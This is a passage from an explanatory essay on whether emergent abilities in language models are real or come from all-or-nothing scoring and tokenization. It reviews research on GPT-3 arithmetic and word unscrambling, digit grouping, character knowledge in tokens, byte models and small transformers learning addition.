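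Multiple-choice answers are often a single letter, so the power of L doesn't matter there. The unevenness comes from a cut-off, because the model gets the mark only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. In the extreme case, raising the probability of the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 on every question of a two-option test raises the score from zero to 100%. Real questions differ in difficulty and reach the cut-off at different model sizes, so a sharp jump requires many of them to reach it at similar sizes.

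### Rare successes that look like zero

Several GPT-3 models scored 0.00% on five-digit addition, with no right answers in 2,000 attempts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with any true success rate up to about 1 in 670. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The smallest nonzero score a test can record is one divided by the number of questions, which Schaeffer and colleagues call the test's resolution. This limit is a serious problem for exact match because the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right, p^L, can be tiny even if the per-token accuracy p is respectable. On ten-token answers, a model that gets 47% of its tokens right will produce about one fully correct answer in 2,000. Weaker models all look much the same on the graph, whether they get 5% or 40% of their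 tokens right. Partial credit is more informative because 2,000 ten-token answers contain 20,000 tokens to mark.

When the researchers generated extra test questions for two arithmetic tasks, all the models they tried scored above chance. The comparison with chance is important, because always answering 9,999 gets one four-digit addition in 10,000 right. (Testers can also measure very low rates by sampling many answers to each question.)

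They plotted these results with accuracy on a logarithmic axis, and the curves look smooth. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that this kind of axis hides the jump, because a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. The objection is fair when judging the size of the last step, which is plainly large. A logarithmic axis is still the right one for checking whether the small models were improving at all.

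### The same answers under two marking rules

For their main experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues chose two tasks on which people had reported jumps: multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. They scored the same set of answers from each model in two ways.

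Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. The same answers improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Exact match scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

Since the answers were identical, the difference between the two graphs can only come from the scoring. That is solid evidence that exact match exaggerates the jump, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes to it. The graphs cover only four models, with none between 6.7B and 175B, the range in which GPT-3's three-digit addition improved sharply. Steady and sudden improvement would look alike across a gap that wide. Berti and colleagues see irregularities even in the edit-distance curves, and note that the claimed match with the mathematical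 model has no error bounds or statistical tests.

Another objection is that edit distance is a poor guide to how good an answer is. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The argument about jumps, however, only requires edit distance to track the error rate per token, which it does reasonably well.

The published GPT-3 table includes the 13B model, which the experiment lacked, so it allows a rough check. Running the formula backwards, the per-digit success rate on three-digit addition is the cube root of the exact-match score, if one treats every answer as three digits long. This gives 11% for the smallest model, barely better than picking digits at random, then 21% for the 6.7B model, 44% for the 13B model and 93% for the largest. (About half the answers actually have four digits. Treating them all that way gives 20,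 31, 54 and 95%.)

By this estimate, the model's ability was growing before the jump, as the argument requires. But a 54-fold increase in size added only 10 percentage points to the per-digit rate, and the doubling from 6.7B to 13B then added 23, so the curve still bends upward after correcting for exact-match scoring. The estimate is weak evidence, because it assumes independent digits and each small model's score is based on between 3 and 18 correct answers. The random seed may also matter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that addition models differing only in seed can split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group.

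### Other tasks, and jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics. If the jumps came from the tasks themselves, they should appear under every reasonable metric. The breakthroughness formula found possible jumps under at most 5 of the 39. The researchers then checked a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for over 92% of them.

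The count of 5 depends on the threshold. Berti and colleagues required a breakthroughness of at least 100, but they think values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. With the threshold at 100, GPT-3's three-digit addition (321) counts as a jump but random insertion (28) doesn't. In one of their examples, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but the formula gives it only 8.5.

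The 92% is hard to interpret because, if most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics anyway, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task under several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others. They also raise the possibility that some jumps are luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give roughly 88,000 curves (the paper's figure is about a million), and a few would look sudden by chance.

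Outputs were available for one of those families, LaMDA, so they could re-mark some of its multiple-choice tasks. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, so lower is better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute this result. A Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75, or the equivalent for other numbers of options, as progress. On the four LaMDA tasks, they find that only the largest model beats guessing, which looks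 like a jump after all. They had to infer how the original graph scaled its scores, so their reading is probable rather than certain. Still, a smooth curve through scores worse than guessing is weak evidence about ability on the task, and I would not count the LaMDA result for either side.

In the last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for scoring rules that would create jumps in image models, where they knew of none reported. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored each network by the share of photographs it rebuilt with an error below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the score stayed flat and then rose sharply. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a group was right.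 These results show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not how often that happened in language models.

### Tasks that share a marking rule

GPT-3's five scrambling tests all use exact-match scoring on the same words, so their answers have the same lengths in tokens. As the models grew, accuracy rose steeply on random insertion, gradually on cycled letters, and barely at all on reversed words. Exact-match scoring may have delayed the improvement on every test, but it can't explain why the tests differ. The differences must come from how quickly the models' chance of producing the right tokens grew on each task.

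The argument is also weak because it assumes that errors on different digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote is false. Carries link the digits. A model writes 1053 from left to right, so it has to allow for carries from columns whose digits it hasn't written yet. Sums with several carries are also harder than sums with none, so mistakes cluster in the harder sums.

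This clustering can change the exact-match score a great deal. Suppose a model gives five-digit answers and gets each digit right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it scores 59%. If they all fall in the same tenth of the answers, it scores 90%, and if no answer has more than one error, it scores 50%. The same per-digit rate can therefore produce any score from 50 to 90%. Exact match still hides partial progress, but p^L is too crude to forecast a particular score.

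### Jumps that survive partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump, because some remain under a finer score. Wei cites a BIG-Bench task in which the model has to rewrite text in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Even the loss on the correct answer has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. He also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. The formula p^L can't turn a steadily rising p into a falling score, so something other than exact match must contribute to the pattern on those tasks.

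Berti and colleagues list further tasks where scores jump even with partial credit, including a modified form of arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and French-English translation. The translation case is less convincing because its metric, BLEU, can be very uneven even though it gives some partial credit. BLEU compares sequences of up to four words with a reference translation and multiplies the results, so a translation without a single matching four-word sequence can score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU rises sharply as errors become slightly rarer.

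Du and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. They trained three models, with 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve benchmarks, and plotted the scores against loss. Copies with equal loss scored about equally well, whatever their size.

On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option, and found the same threshold.

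RACE, a reading test, is one of the eight benchmarks that improved from the start. Like MMLU, it uses multiple-choice questions with solved examples in the prompt. If the format or the marking had produced the flat stretch on MMLU, RACE should have had one too. Du and colleagues suggest that MMLU is simply harder because it requires wide knowledge, whereas RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

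They make a related objection to earlier work by Mengzhou Xia and others, which found that the probability of correct answers on BIG-Bench rises smoothly on almost every task. As a model gets better at predicting text in general, it may give higher probabilities to both the right and the wrong options. It can't choose between them until those probabilities diverge, which in Xia's data happened only near the end of training. The probability of the right answer can therefore rise smoothly even when the model's ability to pick that answer changes late in training.

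Du and colleagues found a bend, after which scores climb gradually. This climb is much milder than the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic, and they did not test bare sums or scrambled words. The value of 2.2 also depends on their mix of text and token vocabulary, so it cannot be assumed to hold for other families of models. For these exam questions, however, all-or-nothing marking does not explain the flat stretch.

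### When only the whole answer is useful

Wei gives a different reply, which accepts the mathematics. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. On this view, exact match measures the ability people care about, so a jump in exact match is a real change for them even if another measure rose smoothly.

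All-or-nothing scoring is right for a calculator but less obviously right for other tasks. An essay with one bad sentence still deserves most of its marks. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no research on whether people's judgements have all-or-nothing thresholds.

Boaz Barak, on the blog Windows on Theory, compares sudden improvement under all-or-nothing scoring to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows continuously with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Both the gradual and the sudden improvement are real.

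He adds that many real tasks are a series of hurdles, especially those that need long reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin everything after it. The formula is the same, with steps in place of tokens. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a chain of 100 steps 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. No examiner imposed that rule, so no change of metric would make the task itself more forgiving. (A model that can notice and repair its own mistakes escapes the calculation to some extent.)

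Anyone can see that the answer to an addition problem consists of digits, and can score each digit separately. Barak argues that for a harder task, nobody may know how to break the problem into steps until some model has solved it. In that case, even if some quantity improves smoothly, nobody would know how to measure it in advance.

### What the argument removes

The evidence does not support a discontinuity. If the per-token accuracy p is a smooth function of model size, then so is p^L, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right, so a jump in exact match is not evidence of a discontinuity. Even the thresholds that Du and colleagues report are changes in slope rather than jumps.

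All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the steepness, but not all of it. GPT-3's gain on three-digit addition was real, and a person who needed correct sums would have noticed it. Exact-match scoring hid earlier progress, which made the start of the gain look more abrupt than it was. However, the rough per-digit estimate still bends at the same place, and the scrambling tests show that tasks scored the same way can behave very differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, likewise concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not others.

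The scoring argument is most useful, but also least complete, on the question of whether jumps can be predicted. Per-token probabilities may show a trend while exact-match scores are still near zero, so Schaeffer and colleagues recommend using continuous metrics for forecasting, or very large tests when only exact match is suitable.

Even then, a small error in predicting p produces a larger error in predicting exact match. Suppose a forecaster expects p to be 0.90 for the next model, and it turns out to be 0.85 or 0.95. For a five-token answer, exact match will be 44% or 77% instead of the expected 59%. For a twenty-token answer, it will be 4% or 36% instead of 12%. The forecaster also has to assume that p will keep rising at its old rate, which it did not do between 6.7B and 13B parameters in the GPT-3 estimate.

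Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*. She argued that the abilities remain unpredictable because the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when. Wei describes an experiment that would address her complaint, in which researchers use the accuracy and loss of several small models to predict the loss of a large one, then convert that loss into an exact-match score. When he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that this works.

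## Letters and digits hidden inside tokens

All-or-nothing scoring can't explain why the largest GPT-3 model recovers 67% of the words on one scrambling test and 0.4% on another. Tokens might, because the tests differ in how much of the answer a model can recognise in the question. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gives the model only an identification number for each one, and nothing in the number for "berry" indicates that the word has two Rs. Digits are tokenized the same way, so unscrambling words and doing sums both require the model to apply rules about individual characters to text it receives in chunks.

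### One word and one sum in pieces

Tokenizers typically cut "strawberry" into *st*, *raw* and *berry*, according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). The table below shows invented examples of how each of the five tests could alter this word, alongside the largest GPT-3 model's score on each test.

| Test | Distorted word | Pieces of the answer that survive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | s.t!r/a w.b!e/r.r!y | none, but every letter stands alone | 67.2% |
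| Anagram, outer pairs kept | stbrwerary | *st* | 39.7% |
| Cycled letters | rawberryst | all three, in a different order | 37.9% |
| Anagram, outer letters kept | swrtbarrey | none | 15.1% |
| Reversed word | yrrebwarts | none | 0.44% |

Reversal is the easiest of these tasks for anyone who can see letters, because it follows a fixed rule and needs no searching or vocabulary, yet GPT-3's score on it is by far the lowest. Reversal breaks up every run of letters, so the model has to know how each token in the question is spelled and then find the tokens that spell the answer. In random insertion, by contrast, the inserted marks leave each letter as a separate token, because GPT-3's tokenizer usually doesn't merge letters with punctuation. The model therefore receives the question already spelled out.

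This ranking is suggestive at best. The anagram tests also require a search through possible words, which makes them harder for reasons unrelated to tokens. Even when a run of letters survives, the tokenizer may cut the distorted word in different places. And rotating "strawberry" by three letters instead of two would have broken up *raw*.

GPT-3's tokenizer split numbers even less consistently. It learned its tokens from the frequency of character sequences in text. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 might therefore have its own token while 711 doesn't. Two four-digit numbers in the same sum could split in different places, for example one into 12 and 34 and the other into 1 and 234. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI switched to splitting numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Writing a number with commas makes the groups start from the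 right.

| | From the left | From the right, with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

In the right-hand column, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 80 + 456 is 536, 302 + 529 is 831, and 8 + 3 is 11. In the left-hand column, the first groups of the two numbers add up to 1182, and a 1 carried from the remaining digits makes it 1183. The first token of the answer can hold only three of those digits, so the 3 goes into the second token, in front of two digits that come from the next pair of groups. This problem arises whenever the answer has more digits than either number in the question.

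### Gwern Branwen's reply to Finnveden

Finnveden had attributed the sudden improvement to models getting "the trick" of a narrow task. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2020 that unscrambling and arithmetic are not all that difficult in themselves. He argued that the trick is learning which characters each token stands for, and that a model has to be large to memorise enough of this to "finally crack the BPE code" (BPE is byte-pair encoding, the method that builds the token list).

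He predicted that models given individual digits or letters would have much smoother learning curves, and that much smaller models would then match the 175B version of GPT-3. As a halfway measure, he thought it might also work to randomly vary how the tokenizer splits the training text, so that the same word appears in several different splits.

One prediction could hold without the other. Small models might do far better with visible digits, yet accuracy might still jump from near zero to near perfect over a narrow range of sizes, only at smaller sizes than before. In that case the tokens would have delayed the jump without causing it, and something about learning to add would still have to explain its shape. If the curve became smooth, the jump would be an artefact of how OpenAI encoded text and would reveal little about reasoning. A few small models are enough to test the first prediction,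 but testing for smoothness takes a whole series of models of different sizes.

### Sums with the digits in view

How a tokenizer groups digits greatly affects accuracy, even for a model that is good at arithmetic. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt. With the default grouping from the left, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right. Adding commas, which group the digits from the right, raised this to 97.8%. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

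Singh and Strouse also tested whether commas help because they are common in ordinary text or because they give the model more tokens to compute with. Dollar signs or hash marks in the same places worked about as well as commas. Extra spaces did not help, and neither did separators that kept the digits grouped from the left.

Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from sums like the one in the table, where the answer is longer than the numbers in the question. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of those right with the default grouping. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The fourth digit falls in the second token, which is where the misalignment should cause errors. The number of carries made no clear difference to accuracy.

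When the examples in the prompt led GPT-3.5 to rewrite the sum with commas before answering, it did almost as well as when the sum was given with commas. It therefore had the information about which digits each token contains, but didn't use it when answering directly. This doesn't fit well with the idea that once a model learns which digits its tokens contain, it can reliably use that knowledge from then on.

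Matteo Muffo, Aldo Cocco and Enrico Bertino came closer to running Gwern's test of small models in *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023). They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 117 million parameters, by training it further on examples of the task. They used 12,000 solved additions and, for a separate model, 12,000 subtractions, none of which appeared in the tests. For multiplication they used 3,000 examples. One version saw plain numbers. A second learned to copy the problem with spaces between the digits, which made each digit its own token, and to answer in that form first. A third, called Calculon, labelled every digit with its place, as in "8 units, 6 tens, 8 hundreds". The test problems were those Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3.

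| Exact match, % | 2-digit + | 3-digit + | 4-digit + | 5-digit + | 5-digit − | 2-digit × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain numbers | 53.4 | 5.6 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2, spaced digits | 90.1 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 0.15 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2, labelled digits (Calculon) | 99.8 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, few-shot | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

A version of GPT-2 with one 1,500th of GPT-3's parameters easily beat it on four- and five-digit addition once GPT-2's digits were separated. GPT-2 also had the advantage of thousands of training examples, while GPT-3 had fifty in its prompt. But the extra training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 got every five-digit addition wrong when it was trained on the same sums without separated digits. Writing the sum out again before answering probably helped as well.

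Spacing out the digits helped less with subtraction than with addition. Accuracy on five-digit subtraction rose only from zero to 0.15%, and on three-digit subtraction the spaced model scored 12% against GPT-3's 94%. Labelling the digits fixed most of this. Muffo and colleagues credit the information about place value, though the labelled format also puts the units first, which suits carrying and borrowing. Spacing had no effect on multiplication. So addition was fairly easy for a small model when the digits were visible, as Gwern expected, but visible digits were not enough for subtraction or multiplication.

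The same researchers also tried the labelled format on the largest GPT-3 model, with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Accuracy fell to 3% on two-digit addition and to zero on longer sums. They suspect that the long prompt distracted the model and kept it from using calculations that had appeared in its training data. The experiment was small, with 100 problems per test, and its settings differed from those of Brown and colleagues. It is also a poor test of Gwern's idea, because GPT-3 was trained entirely on ordinary tokens, and its training data can't have included many numbers written out as units, tens and hundreds.

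Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, also varied the size of the model. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on between 8,192 and 524,288 sums or products. One version used a token for each digit, another for each pair of digits, and a third for each group of three. These are simplified versions of the schemes in real tokenizers, roughly like counting in base 10, base 100 or base 1,000.

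When trained from scratch, models that read numbers as single digits needed less data to reach a given level of performance at every model size, and the advantage did not shrink as the models grew. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since there are only ten digit tokens and each appears at least ten times as often as a token for a larger group of digits. A model that adds token by token also has only 100 possible pairs to learn with single digits, compared with a million with groups of three. When Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tuned models already trained on ordinary text, the difference on addition mostly disappeared.

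A gap that stays open as models grow seems to conflict with what Singh and Strouse saw, since the penalty for bad grouping was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. It also seems to conflict with Gwern, who thought that large models crack the code. Data may be the missing factor. GPT-4 presumably trained on more text as well as having more parameters. The largest Pythia models had the same half a million sums as the small ones, too few to show most of the million pairs more than once or twice. (OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a comparison between them is a rough guide to scale anyway.)

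### Learning to spell without seeing letters

A model that reads tokens can still learn a surprising amount about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, looked for this knowledge in embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its tokens. For each letter, they trained a small classifier to predict from the embedding alone whether a token contains that letter. In both the training and test data, half the tokens contained the letter, and forms of the same word never appeared in both.

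The classifiers' F1 scores, a measure that penalizes both missed letters and false alarms, averaged 93.7 with embeddings from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. With random embeddings they averaged 48.4, about what guessing gives. The older GPT-2 reached 84.3, and larger models generally did better.

Some of the information about a token's letters comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a Y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that recognises adverbs can make a good guess about whether a word contains one. Some comes from the tokenizer's inconsistency, because it splits related strings in different ways that reveal parts of their spelling. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) describes a subtler source. The tokenizer merges characters in a fixed order, so some letters rarely follow a given token, and the neighbouring tokens therefore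 provide weak statistical evidence about the letters in it.

Unscrambling a word depends on the order of its letters, as well as on which letters each token contains. Kaushal and Mahowald found some information about order in token embeddings. A classifier could tell whether one token appears inside another, as "ome" does in "some", with an F1 of 86.6, compared with 70.0 for random embeddings. But later models still have trouble with position. Uzan and Pinter (2026) report in *CharBench* that models answer questions about a letter's position less accurately when the letter is in a longer token. Average accuracy across the models and tasks in *CharBench* (2025), including letter counting, was 50.3%. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that even the leading models of late 2025, which correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry", could miscount if someone added another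 R to the word.

GPT-J is about the size of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, which unscrambled 5% of the harder anagrams and reversed 0.3% of words. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the letters in a token can be recovered from a network long before the network can do much with them.

Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, studied how models learn during training which letters their tokens contain. They built an artificial language whose words are random strings of letters, with one token per word, and trained small models on 19 tasks. Seven tasks involve moving whole words around, and the other twelve involve letters, such as restoring reversed words or words with swapped letters. The models learned the letter tasks late and suddenly, and even later when the language had more words or longer ones.

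Cosma and colleagues explain the timing with percolation, a theory of how networks become connected. The network here can be drawn with tokens on one side, letters on the other, and a line for each token-letter link that the model has learned. For a long time the lines form separate clusters. Once the number of lines passes a critical value, the clusters join into one network and performance rises sharply. According to the theory, this happens after a training time proportional to √(V × K), where V is the number of words and K is the number of letters in each.

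Doubling the number of words should then delay the jump by a factor of 1.41. In their results for two larger models, the jump came later by factors of 1.44 (from 180,000 to 260,000 training steps) and 1.36 (from 81,000 to 110,000). Both are close to the prediction, and the process resembles the code-cracking that Gwern described. The close fit doesn't prove the mechanism, since other processes could also produce square-root scaling.

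The suddenness may be partly due to exact-match scoring, which counts an answer only if a whole 16-word sentence is right. Cosma and colleagues reply that earlier work found the turning points in the same place under more lenient scoring.

They then gave the models a small extra module that reads the letters of each token. The scoring was the same with and without the module, so it can't explain the difference in timing. The table shows the training step at which accuracy on the letter tasks first passed 0.5%, for a language of 8,192 four-letter words.

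| Parameters in the main model | Tokens only | Tokens and letters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |

The 10-million-parameter model with access to letters started to succeed at about the same time as a model 15 times its size without access. This result supports Gwern's prediction about small models, but it comes from an artificial language. With Wikipedia sentences and GPT-2's tokens, the model without access to letters didn't learn the spellings at all during the run.

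Gwern's halfway measure has also had some success. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) randomly varied how words were split during training on ordinary text, so that models saw the same words in different pieces. These models picked up details of spelling while keeping what they learn from standard tokens.

### Models that read bytes

A more direct test is to give a model bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. Each unaccented English letter is one byte. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained byte models and ordinary token models at five sizes and compared them on CUTE, a benchmark of simple text manipulation. Most CUTE tasks involve letters, but some involve whole words, to distinguish models that lack access to the letters from models that don't understand the instructions (*CUTE*, 2024).

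| Parameters | Token model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 400 million | 70.8% | 99.2% |
| 700 million | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 99.9% |

The smallest byte model beats the largest token model by 18 points, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. A byte model does more computation per parameter, because the same text is about four times as long in bytes as in tokens. Even so, the sizes of the training runs imply that the small byte model used less than a fifth of the large token model's training compute. The byte models also had two training aids that the token models lacked, but these seem unlikely to explain an 18-point gap on spelling. Both kinds of model were trained on CUTE-style tasks before the test, so their scores show what each can learn from examples of the task, whereas GPT-3 was given only a prompt.

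For letter tasks, the prediction about small models holds up well. The claim that the rest is easy once a model has access to the letters has held up less well. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting an existing 27-billion-parameter model from tokens to bytes. The converted model improved at operations on characters and stayed level on operations on words, which were already near perfect. But when it had to count, locate or reverse Chinese characters without first reasoning step by step, scores rose only from 6–23% to 25–37%. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so bytes don't represent it as neatly as they do an English letter. The model also lost some of the information it had learned about Chinese characters.

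Tokens have survived partly because byte models need more training compute to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues found that byte models had lower loss than token models with the same number of parameters, but higher loss for the same training compute. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) also reports that byte models do worse at equal compute, with the gap closing as training runs approach 10²² FLOP, a little less than the 6.7B GPT-3 model used.

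### A smoother curve or an earlier jump

These results don't settle whether models improve more smoothly with size when individual characters are visible in their input. On CUTE, the byte models are at the ceiling from the smallest size, so any jump would have to occur below 200 million parameters. The token models improve gradually, but CUTE's score is an average over several tasks, which would smooth out a jump in any one of them.

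In the artificial language, the models with access to letters still show a recognisable take-off, but it comes earlier. GPT-3's results also hint that seeing the letters doesn't remove the jump. Random insertion is the only scrambling test that shows the model the word's letters separately, so on Gwern's account it should have the smoothest curve of the five, but it has the most abrupt one. Gwern could fairly reply that the model still has to write the word in ordinary tokens, and so needs to know how those are spelled.

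To settle the question for arithmetic, researchers would need to train the same network on the same text several times, changing only how the tokenizer splits numbers. Singh and Strouse call this the "gold experiment" and thought it too expensive for a university. It would also have to cover a range of model sizes, including some small enough to fail at addition even when each digit is its own token. Until someone runs it, the better-supported reading is that hiding characters inside tokens delays these jumps, in some cases until models are ten or more times larger, and that at least part of the suddenness comes from learning the task itself.

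## Whether there is one trick to learn

Hidden letters and digits seem to delay jumps rather than create them, so the shape of a jump still needs an explanation. Finnveden's suggestion in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* was that arithmetic and unscrambling are narrow tasks with a trick to them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

- One procedure solves every instance of the task.
- A model that has learned the procedure applies it reliably.
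- Scores therefore go quickly from near zero to near perfect once a model learns it.
- The jump therefore says little about the model's wider ability.

This is stricter than Finnveden's own statement of the idea, which took only a sentence or two. Researchers have since examined how several models add and multiply, and their findings bear on each step. None of those models is GPT-3, so the findings apply to it only by analogy.

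### Adding from the right and from the left

One procedure solves every addition problem. To add 478 and 356 by the school method, a pupil starts with the units column, where 8 + 6 is 14, so she writes 4 and carries 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so she writes 3 and carries 1 again. In the hundreds column, 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 834. Every column uses the same rule, which takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so anyone who knows the 200 possible cases can add numbers of any length.

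A language model normally writes the 8 first. To get it right, the model has to work out whether the tens column will produce a carry, before it has written anything about the tens. In this sum that is easy, because 7 + 5 is more than 9 whatever happens in the units. It is harder when the tens digits add up to exactly 9:

- 443 + 356 = 799
- 448 + 356 = 804

The two sums differ only in one units digit, but the leading digit of the answer changes because a carry from the units passes through the tens. In longer numbers, a carry can pass through every column. For example, 55,555 + 44,444 is 99,999, and adding one to the first number changes every digit of the answer, giving 100,000.

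*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that if a method adds two numbers by writing the leftmost digit of the sum first, it needs every digit of both numbers before it writes anything. A method that starts with the rightmost digit needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry at each step.

But a model can score very well on addition without having the full procedure. It could compute the carry into each column from only the two digits in the next column to the right, carrying 1 if they add up to 10 or more and ignoring everything further along. This shortcut fails only when a column adds up to exactly 9 and also receives a carry. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the shortcut would get 95.5% of two-digit additions completely right, 91% of three-digit ones and 83% of five-digit ones.

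### A small network that learns to add

Lee and colleagues trained a small transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, only on additions of numbers up to 999. It had 10.6 million parameters, and every character was its own token. One version was trained on sums written in the usual order, and another on sums with the digits of the answer reversed, so that the answer to 478 + 356 was written as 438.

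In the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 training sums. With reversed answers, the network went from being unable to add to adding perfectly somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 training sums. Both versions had the same tokens and the same scoring, so neither can explain why only one of them reached the top. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the usual order, because only the reversed sums had a marker at each end, and markers of this kind seem to help.)

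This is good evidence for part of Finnveden's argument. The network quickly and completely learned to add when the digits were written in an order that made a simple rule sufficient. Otherwise, it got stuck at a score not far below what the one-column shortcut would give, though that may be a coincidence. However, the jump came from increasing the number of training sums while the network stayed the same size, and the network was trained only on sums. It is therefore only a rough guide to jumps between smaller and larger models trained on ordinary text.

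Lee and colleagues also offer an explanation for the speed. In a table of all the sums of two numbers below 100, the rows are so closely related that a few entries determine the rest. Someone who sees that 3 + 4 is 7, 3 + 6 is 9 and 5 + 4 is 9 can work out that 5 + 6 must be 9 + 9 − 7, or 11, without knowing what the row and column labels mean. A standard algorithm for completing such tables fails when it has too few entries, but fills in almost the whole table correctly once the number of entries passes a threshold. For this table of 10,000 sums, the threshold was about 1,500 entries. The small network began to add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when it was trained on about the same number of sums.

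But the network was doing more than completing a table. Lee and colleagues removed half of the numbers below 1,000 from the training sums, which left entire rows and columns of the table blank. No table-completing algorithm can fill those in, yet the network trained on answers written with their digits reversed still added the missing numbers correctly.

In another test, no training number had a 5 in the units place. Accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%, although the network had seen plenty of 5s in the other columns. A pupil using the carry method would apply the same rule to a 5 in any column. The networks also did poorly on numbers of a length missing from the training data, even when they had trained on both shorter and longer ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that their models had done more than memorise answers but had not learned a flexible algorithm.

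So scores jumped to perfect while the general procedure was still missing. This suggests that a jump does not require learning a single general procedure, and that a perfect score on one test is weak evidence that a model has learned one.

### How larger models add short numbers

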